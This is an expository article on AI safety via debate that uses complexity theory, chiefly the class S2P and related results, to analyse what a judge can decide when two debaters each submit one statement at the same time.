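# What AI debate can decide when each side speaks once, at the same time

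## What it means to say how much a debate can decide

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that training systems to win such arguments would also train them to tell the truth, since a false claim gives the opponent something to expose. How much a debate can settle depends on its format, especially how often each side speaks and what it has read before speaking. In the shortest format with two speakers, each side submits one statement without seeing the other's. Results in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, limit what a judge can settle from such an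 exchange, probably to far less than a long debate allows.

### The debate game

In the basic game, two agents receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. In training, two copies of a model debate each other with the judge's verdict as the reward, so each copy has to improve to keep up with the other. After training, the system can answer without debating.

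Irving and colleagues explain the idea through the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good. But if a second strong player answers the move and the two keep taking turns until the game ends, the novice only has to count the score. The same should hold for arguments if, in their words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They call this their central claim and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

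Experiments so far have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When weaker language models were the judges, debate brought no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes lowered accuracy. Results like these depend on the particular judges and debaters, so we have to abstract away from both to ask what a format could achieve at its best.

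### Putting a procedure in the judge's place

Irving and colleagues do this by replacing the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, and by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. On an input of length n = 100, an algorithm that needs n³ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. The judge is then weak but reliable, and the debaters are ideal players who never miss an argument.

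A debate format is designed to decide a whole family of yes/no questions, such as "Is the number N prime?" for every N. A single question would be trivial, since a judge could have its answer built in. One debater argues for yes and the other for no. The designer picks one fixed polynomial-time procedure that reads the question and the statements and names the winner, and uses it as the judge for every question in the family. The format decides the family if some such procedure lets the side that is right always win, whatever the opponent says. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) splits this into two conditions. When the answer is yes, the honest debater for yes must beat every possible opponent, and when it is no, the honest debater for no must do the same. The families that a format can decide form a complexity class, which measures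 the format's power.

The theory assumes that the judge has no prejudices and never tires, and that a debater who has a winning line always finds it. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and do not expect any practical training method to reach everything the theory permits. They conclude, more modestly, that a weak judge need not hold back a strong system, since in theory the limit could lie with the models and the ability to train them. They also list as a gap in their account that its judges are "limited but free of error". Later theorists have kept the approach. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for instance, the computation corresponds to a plan written in ordinary language, and human judgement is modelled as a helper that answers particular questions about the plan.

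### From no turns to many

With the judge fixed in this way, a format's power depends on how many turns the debaters get. Irving and colleagues start with zero turns and work up, and at each step they name the kind of machine learning they think corresponds to it.

With no turns, the judge answers alone. The questions a polynomial-time procedure can answer by itself make up the class P. The everyday counterpart is a task a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper.

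With one turn, a debater called Alice submits a statement x and the judge checks it. The judge may be unable to find x but can recognise it as correct. The questions that this kind of debate can decide form the class NP. Its formula, ∃x H(q, x), means "there is some x for which the judge H accepts the question q". Irving and colleagues compare this to a robot's backflip, which a person can judge without being able to work out the movements. Nobody speaks for the other side, but if the true answer is no, Alice still loses because no statement would satisfy the judge.

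The second turn brings in an opponent, Bob, who reads Alice's statement and replies once. Alice now needs a statement that survives every possible reply, which gives the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), "there is an x such that for every y, H accepts". This is the class Σ2P (read "sigma-two-P"). The 2018 paper's example is choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, these two turns are enough to find the best one without the judge seeing the full list, because whenever Alice names anything less, Bob names something better and wins. As a yes/no question, this might be "Is the best destination in the United States?", where Alice must name an American destination that nothing Bob offers can beat. A more technical example is whether a smaller circuit could do the same job as a given electronic circuit. Alice submits a smaller circuit,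 Bob looks for an input on which the two behave differently, and the judge runs both on that input.

Often the judge cannot rank two destinations just by looking at them. Bali looks warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and moves the class up a level. The levels for every fixed number of turns make up the polynomial hierarchy. A fixed number can be large, such as a thousand, but it stays the same however long the question is.

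If the number of turns may instead grow with the length of the question, as some fixed power of it, debate can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues state this as a theorem, and their examples of PSPACE problems include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves and the exact count of primes below a very large number. Debate can decide nothing beyond PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could play through every possible debate in turn, reusing its memory and keeping track only of the current line of argument. The link between long alternating games and limited memory is decades older than AI debate, and it is still the reference point. For example, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses it in studying how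 little of the transcript a judge needs to read.

| Turns | Formula | Class | Corresponding machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ2P | two-round games |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | level n of the polynomial hierarchy | n-round games |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | variable-round games |

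Each class in the table contains those above it. Nobody has proved that any class is larger than the one above it, or even that P differs from PSPACE, but almost all complexity theorists believe these classes do differ. The usual belief is that allowing one more alternation between the sides always lets a debate settle more problems. *Advanced Complexity Theory* (Sudan and Quinonez, 2007), a set of MIT lecture notes that already treats "the debate" as a model of computation, calls this the Infinite Hierarchy Assumption. Any claim that a short format is weaker than a long one rests on some assumption of this sort.

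### Both sides at once

The table has no row for a single simultaneous exchange, because the debaters alternate in every row from the second turn onwards. In a simultaneous exchange, Alice and Bob each receive the question and write one statement of polynomial length without seeing the other's. The judge then applies a rule to the question and both statements to name the winner. The side that is right must have a statement that wins against anything the opponent could have submitted. The questions for which some judge's rule guarantees this form the class S2P, which complexity theorists have studied for its own sake, most recently in *Search versus Decision for S2P* (Fortnow, 2025). Writers on AI debate do not seem to have discussed the class by name, so the limit on this format comes from complexity theory rather than from research on AI.

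This format differs from a debate of one statement and one reply, though both have two statements and one verdict. In the vacation example, Bob reads "Alaska" before he writes, so he can aim his whole statement at Alaska's weaknesses. In the simultaneous version, he and Alice must each write something that holds up whatever the other has chosen.

A more frequent confusion comes from the word "simultaneous", which in most experiments describes debates of several rounds. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds in which both debaters wrote at the same time and could see all earlier rounds. From the second round on, each debater could reply to what the other had said. The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues had the same structure. Accuracy figures from such debates are weak evidence about an exchange that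 stops after one round. In the formal definition in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, both debaters send a message in each of k rounds, and each message may depend only on earlier rounds. Setting k to 1 gives the single simultaneous exchange. Larger values of k include ordinary turn-taking, since a debater can pass by sending an empty message.

The idea of having both sides speak at once goes back to the 2018 proposal, where its purpose was fairness, since the second speaker has heard more and the first may set the terms. Irving and colleagues had seen a small case of this in their own experiment, in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. In the version with four pixels and no commitment to a claim beforehand, the honest player won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when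 moving second. They suggested that both agents instead make their statements at the same time at every step, having seen all the earlier steps. They meant this for debates of many steps and did not propose cutting the debate to one. They also warned that the resulting game might be "noisier or harder to learn". When turns alternate, there is a best move at each point, but when they are simultaneous there may be only a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing theirs alone, and an equilibrium strategy can involve choosing at random.

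Later evidence supports the worry about order. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared turn-taking and simultaneous debates on subjective questions, with a language model as judge, and found that turn-taking significantly favoured whoever spoke second. Carro and colleagues therefore avoided turn-taking in their 2026 experiments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) kept it for the detective-story debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* but varied which side opened, with the first speaker accusing the true culprit in two of the four stories and an innocent suspect in the other two.

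In another format, which Khan and colleagues call interactive debate, the judge can comment after each round, ask for clarification or question one side, and both debaters see what the judge writes. The debaters learn what the judge doubts and can respond to it. In a single simultaneous exchange, the judge takes no part until both statements are in, and the debaters cannot write again.

The closest experimental relative of the single exchange is double consultancy, a baseline in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). One judge sees speeches for both answers, but neither speaker sees the other's claims. Comparing it with debate shows how much refutation contributes to the judge's decision. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also uses this baseline, with two experts who each write a five-turn argument independently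 and a judge who reads the arguments in random order. Because neither expert can respond to the other, each expert's five turns amount to one long statement.

### Choosing between two answers

Outside debate research, the same form appears wherever someone picks the better of two answers that AI systems wrote independently. Such comparisons are the usual source of data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a chatbot on people's preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes this comparison as a game. Given a prompt x, one player chooses a response y and the other chooses a response y′, neither seeing the other's response first. A preference model gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Each player's payoff is the probability that their response wins, so the two payoffs add up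 to one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the same game as a matrix, with a row for each response of one player and a column for each response of the other. Chen, Foster and Hazan (2023) treat AI safety via debate as one of a wider family of games in which the moves are pieces of language.

A rater comparing two drafts usually has not assigned one to argue for yes and the other for no, and the preference model returns a probability, whereas a debate judge's rule returns a winner. Writers cannot answer each other in either case. If the drafts do take opposite sides of a yes/no question and the rater chooses between them by a fixed polynomial-time rule, the comparison is a single simultaneous exchange and has the same limit.

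## What a judge can decide from two statements made at the same time

Ran Canetti (1996) and, independently, Russell and Sundaram (1995) introduced the class S2P. Russell and Sundaram's paper, *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, came out in a journal in 1998. All three researchers wanted to determine more exactly which problems a computer can solve quickly if it may flip coins. Russell and Sundaram also wanted to understand contests in which a judge hears two competing provers who lack complete access to each other's strategies. They knew of earlier research on such contests, and a question from the computer scientist Uriel Feige had prompted their work. They studied the case without any interaction as a first step.

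### The definition

Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. For a question q, write H(q, y, z) = 1 if the judge's rule names Alice as the winner when she submits y and Bob submits z, and H(q, y, z) = 0 if it names Bob. A family of yes/no questions belongs to S2P if there is a polynomial-time rule H such that

- if the answer to q is yes, ∃y ∀z H(q, y, z) = 1;
- if the answer to q is no, ∃z ∀y H(q, y, z) = 0.

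The side that is right has a statement of polynomial length that wins no matter what the other side submits. The informal description of the class in the online catalogue Complexity Zoo resembles a debate, with a prover and a disprover who submit simultaneous moves to a referee.

Alice and Bob can't both have a winning statement. If y₀ beat everything Bob could submit and z₀ beat everything Alice could submit, H(q, y₀, z₀) would have to be 1 because Alice wins and 0 because Bob wins, but the rule gives only one verdict. So if Alice has a winning statement, Bob has none, and the answer must be yes.

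Sometimes, though, neither side has a winning statement, just as no move in rock-paper-scissors beats all the others. Many judges' rules behave like this on some questions. Such a rule doesn't meet the definition, which requires that on every question in the family one side has a winning statement.

Fortnow pictures the rule as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each statement Alice could submit and a column for each of Bob's. The answer is yes if some row is all ones and no if some column is all zeros. If the statements are 1,000 bits long, the table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows and as many columns, and the judge computes only one cell.

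In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, both debaters may state the same answer, but here Alice always argues for yes. Canetti's version of the definition is closer to their game, since either player may argue for either answer and each must be able to secure the right verdict. Cai (2001), in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP*, sketches why both versions give the same class. Every statement begins with a digit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If both statements begin with the same digit, the judge returns that answer. If they differ, the judge treats the one beginning with 1 as Alice's and the other as Bob's, and applies H. Either player can then secure the right verdict by making the winning statement for the correct answer, so the judge can decide the same questions whether or not the designer assigns sides.

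### A fact about the best solution

If every yes in a family of questions has a proof that the judge can check, the rule can ignore Bob and check what Alice submits, so the simultaneous exchange covers NP. If every no has such a proof, the rule can check Bob's statement instead, so the exchange also covers coNP. It can do more when the rule uses both statements, and a very small formula is enough to show how.

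The formula is (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂), which is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. We can write an assignment as two digits, so that 10 means x₁ is true and x₂ is false. The satisfying assignments are 01 and 10, and 10 is the larger as a binary number. The question is whether the largest satisfying assignment ends in 1. It ends in 0, so the answer is no and Bob should win.

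Each debater submits an assignment. The judge throws out any that doesn't satisfy the formula and reads the last digit of the largest one left. Alice wins if that digit is 1. Bob wins if it is 0 or if no assignment is left. The winner for every possible pair of statements is as follows.

| | Bob: 00 | Bob: 01 | Bob: 10 | Bob: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: 00 | Bob | Alice | Bob | Bob |
| Alice: 01 | Alice | Alice | Bob | Alice |
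| Alice: 10 | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Alice: 11 | Bob | Alice | Bob | Bob |

If Bob submits 10, he wins whatever Alice submits, so the column for 10 is the column of zeros in Fortnow's picture. Alice would like to submit 11, which is larger than 10 and ends in 1, but it doesn't satisfy the formula. Her 01 is valid and beats three of Bob's four statements, but an ideal Bob submits the fourth, 10.

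On its own, the assignment 10 proves that the formula has a satisfying assignment ending in 0, but not that every larger assignment fails. With two variables the judge could try all four possibilities, but with 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰, and nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that all the larger ones fail. The judge doesn't need that proof because if the largest satisfying assignment ended in 1, Alice would have submitted it and won.

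The same idea works for other questions about a best solution, such as "Does some shortest tour of these fifty cities go straight from Lyon to Turin?" Alice submits a tour with that leg, Bob submits any tour he likes, and the judge adds up the distances. The shorter tour wins, and Alice wins a tie.

### Putting a whole computation into one statement

Another way to find the largest satisfying assignment is to ask a series of questions to an NP oracle, which answers any question in NP correctly in one step. For the small formula, the procedure first asks whether some satisfying assignment has x₁ = 1, and the oracle answers yes. It then asks whether one has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, and the oracle answers no, so the largest must be 10. A formula with 300 variables takes about 300 questions. P^NP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve with an NP oracle. The procedure has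 time to ask only polynomially many questions, but each one may depend on the answers to earlier ones.

Russell and Sundaram proved that everything in P^NP also lies in S2P, so that two debaters who each speak once can stand in for the helper. For NP questions their protocol goes like this:

1. Each debater works through the procedure and writes down, in order, the answers that the helper would give.
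2. Next to each yes, the debater adds a proof. A no stands alone.
3. The judge runs the procedure, taking the helper's answers from the lists for as long as the lists agree.
4. At the first question where the lists differ, one debater has answered yes and the other no. The judge checks the proof next to the yes. If it is sound, the debater who answered yes wins, and if not, the other debater wins.
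5. If the lists never differ, they lead to the same result, and the judge goes by that.

An honest list beats every dishonest one. Both lists give the same answers before their first difference, so those answers are correct and both debaters are answering the same question when they first disagree. If the true answer to that question is yes, the honest debater has supplied a sound proof, which passes the check. If the true answer is no, the opponent must have answered yes, and the proof given with that answer fails the check because no sound proof exists.

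The judge has to look at the first difference because a single false answer can change which questions the procedure asks next, and after that the two lists no longer correspond line by line. In the small formula, Alice might claim that no satisfying assignment has x₁ = 1. The procedure would then ask her about 01, and she could truthfully say that it works and prove it. Everything on her list after the first line would be true, and the result would be an assignment ending in 1, as she wants. But Bob answers yes on his first line and gives 10 as proof, so she loses there. She could instead agree with Bob on the first question and claim on the second that 11 works, but 11 fails the check.

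The judge has little to do. If the procedure has a thousand questions, the judge reads at most two thousand answers and checks one proof. The debaters have to prove every yes answer in advance, because neither knows which answer the other will dispute.

Russell and Sundaram's theorem also covers a helper that answers questions in S2P instead of NP, and the procedure still decides nothing outside S2P. Each entry in a list then includes a statement for its own small simultaneous exchange, and at the first difference the judge applies the rule for that exchange to the two entries. So if a designer splits a hard question into many easier ones, holds a separate simultaneous exchange on each, and lets later questions depend on earlier verdicts, one exchange on the original question could have settled it. The theorem applies only to designs in which only the verdicts carry over from one exchange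 to the next. If the debaters can read and answer each other's earlier statements, the debate has several rounds and the theorem no longer applies.

### Letting the debaters supply the coin flips

S2P also contains the class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur, in which a single prover submits a proof and the judge checks it using coin flips, accepting a small chance of error. The judge in S2P has no coins, so Russell and Sundaram have the debaters supply the flips. The difficulty is stopping either side from rigging them.

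The check uses r coin flips, and the judge builds in enough repetition that, for a question of length n, at most a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all coin sequences give a misleading result, even counting every false proof Alice might try. Alice submits her proof and r coin sequences, and Bob submits r² sequences. The judge combines each of Alice's sequences with each of Bob's, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ, and runs the check on every combination. Alice wins if, for every sequence of Bob's, at least one of hers makes the check succeed.

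If Alice has a good proof, nearly all coin sequences make the check succeed. Suppose she picks her r sequences at random. For any one sequence of Bob's, the chance that all r combinations fail is at most 2⁻ⁿʳ. Bob has only 2ʳ possible sequences, so the chance that any of them defeats her is at most 2ʳ × 2⁻ⁿʳ, which is below 1 once n is at least 2. So some choice of r sequences works against every sequence Bob could send. If Alice has no good proof, a similar count shows that Bob has a list that always contains at least one sequence that defeats all of hers.

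So a judge that can't use randomness can decide just as much in this format as one that can. Ghosh and Watrous (2020) note in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* that the limit also stays the same if the debaters and the judge can all act at random, provided the right side still wins with high probability.

### A judge with a consistent ranking

A judge looking for the largest satisfying assignment ranks all possible statements in a single order, with valid ahead of invalid and larger ahead of smaller. The definition of S2P doesn't require such a ranking. A judge might compare two holidays on warmth, price and travel time and choose the one that wins on two of the three. Such a judge can prefer Alaska to Bali, Bali to Crete, and Crete to Alaska. This rule could still meet the definition, as long as one side always has a statement that beats every statement the other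 could make.

Korten and Pitassi (2024), in *Strong vs. Weak Range Avoidance and the Linear Ordering Principle*, defined L2P, the class that results if the judge has to be consistent. For each question, a polynomial-time rule must rank all strings of a certain length in one order, and the first digit of the top string must give the right answer. In the debate version, each side submits a string that begins with the answer it defends, and the higher-ranked string wins. A ranking of finitely many strings always has a top string, so the side defending the right answer can always win by submitting it, and L2P therefore lies inside S2P.

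If the judge can rank any two destinations, two simultaneous statements are enough to decide the vacation question from the previous section, whether the best destination is in the United States. Alice names the best American destination, Bob names the best one elsewhere, and the judge picks the better of the two, so Bob doesn't need to reply to Alice.

Russell and Sundaram's protocol also fits a ranking, after a small change. The ranking puts every list that contains an unsound proof at the bottom. It orders the others like words in a dictionary, by the first answer on which they differ, with yes ahead of no, and uses alphabetical order for lists that differ only in their proofs. A list whose answers are all true ranks first, because a list with a false answer could overtake it only by answering yes, with a sound proof, to a question whose true answer is no. Korten and Pitassi proved that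 L2P contains both P^NP and MA, so a consistent judge is enough for the main examples of what a simultaneous exchange can do.

A designer may not know whether the judge's ranking is consistent. Korten and Pitassi address this with a search problem they call the Linear Ordering Principle, in which the task is to find either the top of a supposed ranking or a flaw in it. A flaw is a string that is ahead of itself, a pair of strings in which neither is ahead of the other, or three strings a, b and c where a is ahead of b and b is ahead of c but a is not ahead of c. In the corresponding exchange, each player may submit either a string or a flaw. A genuine flaw beats any string, and if both players submit genuine flaws, the alphabetically first one wins. The judge gets the top string if the ranking is consistent and a flaw if it isn't.

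Later results place L2P more exactly. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle*, Hirsch and Volkovich (2025) proved that L2P contains every problem a polynomial-time procedure can solve with a helper that answers MA-type questions. They also proved that every problem in L2P can be solved in polynomial time with a helper for approximate counting, which estimates, to within a constant factor, how many inputs a given circuit accepts. *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (2025) shows that, with an NP oracle, the search for the top string can be turned into following a single path to its only end, with a score that improves at every step.

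*Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) proves that for every fixed power k, L2P contains a family of questions that circuits of size nᵏ can't decide. Korten and Pitassi left open whether L2P equals S2P, that is, whether an inconsistent judge can settle something that a consistent one can't.

### The upper limit

Cai proved that S2P lies inside ZPP^NP, the class of families that a polynomial-time procedure can settle with an NP oracle and coin flips. The procedure never gives a wrong answer, but with small probability it gives no answer and has to start again.

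His proof replaces the debate with a search. The search keeps a list of Alice's statements, starting with any one of them, and uses the oracle to check which of Bob's statements beat everything on the list. If none do, the answer is yes, because a no would guarantee Bob a statement that beats all of Alice's. If many do, the search uses the oracle to draw a random sample of them and look for a statement of Alice's that beats the whole sample. If there is none, the answer is no. If there is one, it very probably beats at least half of Bob's remaining statements, and the search adds it to the list. After polynomially many rounds, few enough of Bob's statements remain to test one by one. The search can settle the question without finding a winning statement for either side.

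*The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* (Hirsch and Volkovich, 2026) gives the tightest bound so far, showing that approximate counting is enough to decide every problem in S2P. Hirsch and Volkovich had earlier shown the same for L2P. Given the judge's rule and a question, their algorithm finds a small set of statements for one side such that every opposing statement loses to at least one of them. Only the side that is right can have such a set, because by definition the right side always has a statement that beats every opposing statement. The algorithm builds the set over several rounds. In each round, it estimates whether ones or zeros are more common in what is left of Fortnow's table, then picks a statement for the leading side that beats at least a quarter of the remaining opposing statements.

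P^NP and MA therefore lie inside S2P. S2P lies inside ZPP^NP and also inside Σ2P, the class for one statement and one reply.

### What the exchange is worth to a judge

ZPP^NP differs from P^NP only in allowing coin flips, which theorists generally expect to add little power. Hirsch and Volkovich's 2026 paper shows that S2P equals P^NP if a polynomial-time procedure with an NP oracle can do approximate counting without coin flips. Ronen Shaltiel and Christopher Umans showed in 2006 how to count this way under a hardness assumption, and Hirsch and Volkovich credit the equality under such an assumption to that earlier work. Under assumptions of this type, roughly, certain problems solvable in exponential time need exponentially large circuits. Nobody has proved Shaltiel and Umans's assumption, but it follows from the one theorists use to remove coin flips from a related kind of proof.

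An unconditional proof of the equality would have to use how the judge's rule works. Suppose a procedure can learn about a ranking only by asking how pairs of strings compare, and its NP questions must also be about such comparisons. Korten and Pitassi's results, together with earlier ones they cite, imply that without coin flips no such procedure can always find the top string, or a flaw, with a polynomial amount of work, although two debaters can name it. Even so, Korten and Pitassi wrote that nobody had given an example of a natural problem that is in S2P but in none of its more traditional subclasses.

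With a single simultaneous exchange, a judge can decide about as much as with an assistant who truthfully answers polynomially many NP questions. Each "yes" can come with a proof for the judge to check, but when the answer is "no", usually nothing short enough to check would show that a proof doesn't exist. If a debater falsely answers "no", the opponent's list has a "yes" to the same question with a proof, so the judge can accept a "no" that the opponent hasn't contested.

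Many practical questions have this form, such as whether a program can crash within a given number of steps and which input of limited length crashes it soonest. An engineer who can run the program but can't try every input can answer both from two statements, as long as each debater submits the best input it can find.

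## Why a missing reply lowers the limit

If Bob can reply to a false proof, he only needs to find one mistake in it and can ignore every other false proof Alice might have written. In a single simultaneous exchange, he loses this advantage because he must speak before seeing her proof, and this lowers the limit on what the debate can decide.

1. Because Bob doesn't see Alice's statement, his own depends on the question alone, and the same text has to meet whatever she submits.
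2. If the true answer is no, that one text must therefore defeat every false proof Alice could write.
3. If the true answer is yes, Alice's one text must survive every objection Bob could write.
4. A single simultaneous exchange can therefore settle only questions where every no has an all-purpose refutation and every yes has an all-purpose proof, both short enough to write down and simple enough for a polynomial-time judge to use.

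A reply would remove the first step, since Bob could then tailor his refutation to the lie. The question about the largest satisfying assignment didn't need a reply, because Bob's assignment 10 worked against anything Alice could submit.

### Either side may go first

A judge's rule that works for simultaneous statements also works if one side is allowed to reply. Suppose a rule H meets the definition of S2P, and let Alice speak first and Bob reply. If the answer is yes, Alice has a statement that no reply beats, so ∃y ∀z H(q, y, z) = 1 is true. If the answer is no, Bob has a statement that beats everything she could open with, so the formula is false. The formula is therefore true exactly when the answer is yes, which puts the family in Σ2P.

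If Bob speaks first and Alice replies, the formula becomes ∀z ∃y H(q, y, z) = 1, "for every z there is a y such that H accepts". The questions with formulas of this form make up the class Π2P (read "pi-two-P"). If the answer is yes, Alice can reply with her winning statement whatever Bob says. If the answer is no, Bob can open with his winning statement z₀, and no reply from Alice wins. S2P therefore lies in the overlap of Σ2P and Π2P, written Σ2P ∩ Π2P.

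The overlap is probably larger than S2P. A question belongs to it if one rule works when Alice opens and another, possibly quite different, works when Bob opens, whereas a simultaneous exchange needs a single rule that doesn't depend on the order. Russell and Sundaram gave evidence that needing a single rule is a real restriction. In debate terms, their construction uses two huge tables of zeros and ones, which the judge can inspect only one cell at a time. They fill the tables so that the first has a row of all ones exactly when the second has at least one 1 in every row. The question is whether the first table has such a row.

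If Bob can reply, Alice names a row of the first table and he answers with a column where that row has a 0. If Alice can reply, Bob names a row of the second table that he claims contains no 1s, and she answers with a column where it has a 1. In both cases the judge looks up one cell. Without a reply, Bob has to choose a column of the first table without knowing Alice's row, and Alice has to choose a column of the second table without knowing Bob's.

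Russell and Sundaram built tables of this type that defeat every simultaneous judge whose rule uses the cells only "positively", meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a win for Alice into a win for Bob. They left open whether some tables defeat judges without that restriction. Even if such tables exist, they would be only indirect evidence, since a judge who can only look up cells is weaker than one who can study how the table was made.

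### The two-by-two grid

In Fortnow's picture of a judge's rule, the smallest grid in which a reply makes a difference has two rows and two columns.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: heads | 1 | 0 |
| Alice: tails | 0 | 1 |

If Bob replies, he wins every time, because he can see which row Alice has chosen and each row contains a 0. When both speak at once, neither has a statement that always wins, because neither column is all zeros and neither row is all ones. If Alice replied instead, she would win every time, so under this rule the last speaker wins whatever the true answer is.

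When Bob can reply, he sees Alice's row before he picks a column, so a "no" answer requires only a 0 somewhere in every row. When they speak simultaneously, a "no" requires one column that is all zeros. Suppose the grid has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows and as many columns. Each row has a single 0, in a different column for each row, and ones everywhere else. Bob always wins if he can reply, but if he can't, whichever column he picks beats exactly one of Alice's 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements.

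A designer can help Bob by letting him submit several columns at once and giving him the win if any of them has a 0 in Alice's row. This does nothing for him in the enlarged grid, where a reply is indispensable because each lie has its own refutation, so a thousand columns beat only a thousand of Alice's statements. It helps a great deal if zeros are common. Suppose each cell were filled by flipping a fair coin. A random list of 1,001 columns would have no 0 in a given row with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹. Across 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, such a list would miss half a row on average, so some list of that length must miss none. Bob could submit that list without knowing Alice's row, so a reply is much less useful when each lie has many refutations.

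Two debaters speaking in turn could argue about whether a short list exists. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2004) shows that a single simultaneous exchange can decide a relaxed version of this question. In the terms used here, a small circuit describes a grid with 2ⁿ rows, and either some k columns together have a 0 in every row, or no k × n/log n columns do. Bob submits k columns, Alice submits a list of rows, and Bob wins if his columns have a 0 in every row on her list. In the first case, Bob submits those k columns and wins. In the second, Alice can build a winning list one row at a time. Some row always defeats at least a fraction 1/n of the choices Bob has left, so after polynomially many rows he has none.

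They also showed that every question in S2P can take this form. If Bob has a winning statement, one column covers the whole grid. If Alice has one, her row is all ones, so no choice of columns covers the grid. Finding a short list of refutations is therefore as hard as any question this format can decide.

### Catching every small circuit

The example in the first section was whether a smaller circuit, of size at most s, could always give the same output as a given electronic circuit C with n input bits. If Bob can reply to Alice, he needs only one input where her circuit differs from C.

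Without a reply, Bob has to submit a list of inputs, and the judge runs Alice's circuit and C on all of them. If the answer is no, every circuit of size s differs from C on some input, and Bob's list must include such an input for each circuit. If we measure size by the number of bits it takes to describe a circuit, there may be 2ˢ circuits, or about 10³⁰¹ when s is 1,000, and they may be wrong on different inputs.

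A short list would be impossible if the errors were spread thinly enough. Suppose that for every input there was a circuit of size s that was wrong on that input and nowhere else. Bob would have to list all 2ⁿ inputs. But Alice could then combine any three of these circuits into one that runs them all and returns the majority's answer. At most one of the three is wrong on any input, so the majority is always right, and the function would have an exact circuit of size little more than 3s. If Bob knows that no circuit anywhere near that small computes the function, the errors can't be spread like this.

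This idea leads to a general theorem in Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994). For large enough n, if every exact circuit for a function on n-bit inputs has size at least 27ns, then there is a list of 9s inputs, called an anti-checker, on which every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth wrong. For example, with 100-bit inputs and s equal to 1,000, the function would have to require circuits of size 2.7 million or more, and Bob would list 9,000 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible inputs. Every one of the 10³⁰¹ small circuits would fail on at least 1,500 of them.

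The proof uses a game in which one player picks a circuit of size s and the other picks an input. The second player wins if the circuit gives the wrong output. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, a player is no worse off announcing in advance the probabilities with which they will choose. So either the first player can choose circuits at random in a way that, on every input, gives the right output with probability clearly above one half, or the second can choose inputs at random in a way that makes every circuit of size s wrong nearly half the time.

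In the first case, the majority vote of a sample of these circuits is right on every input. The sample needs a number of circuits proportional to n, so the voting circuit has size proportional to ns. The theorem assumes that no circuit of that size is exact, so the second case must hold. A single sample of inputs, with a length proportional to s, is then enough to include, for every small circuit, an input it gets wrong.

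Bob needs a short list on which every circuit of size s makes at least one error, rather than errors on a sixth of the inputs. Lipton and Young show that such a list exists if the function has no circuit smaller than 3ns, so the simultaneous exchange can distinguish that function from one with a circuit of size s. If the function's smallest circuit falls between these sizes, there may be neither a circuit of size s for Alice to submit nor a short list for Bob. For any list of this length, a circuit of size proportional to ns can store the right answers, so no such list catches every circuit of that size. The gap is therefore not just a weakness of the proof.

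For the relaxed question, Fortnow and colleagues also describe a polynomial-time procedure that uses coin flips and an NP oracle. Given a circuit whose smallest equivalent has size s, it can produce an equivalent circuit of size proportional to ns + n log n. The procedure was already implicit in research from 1996.

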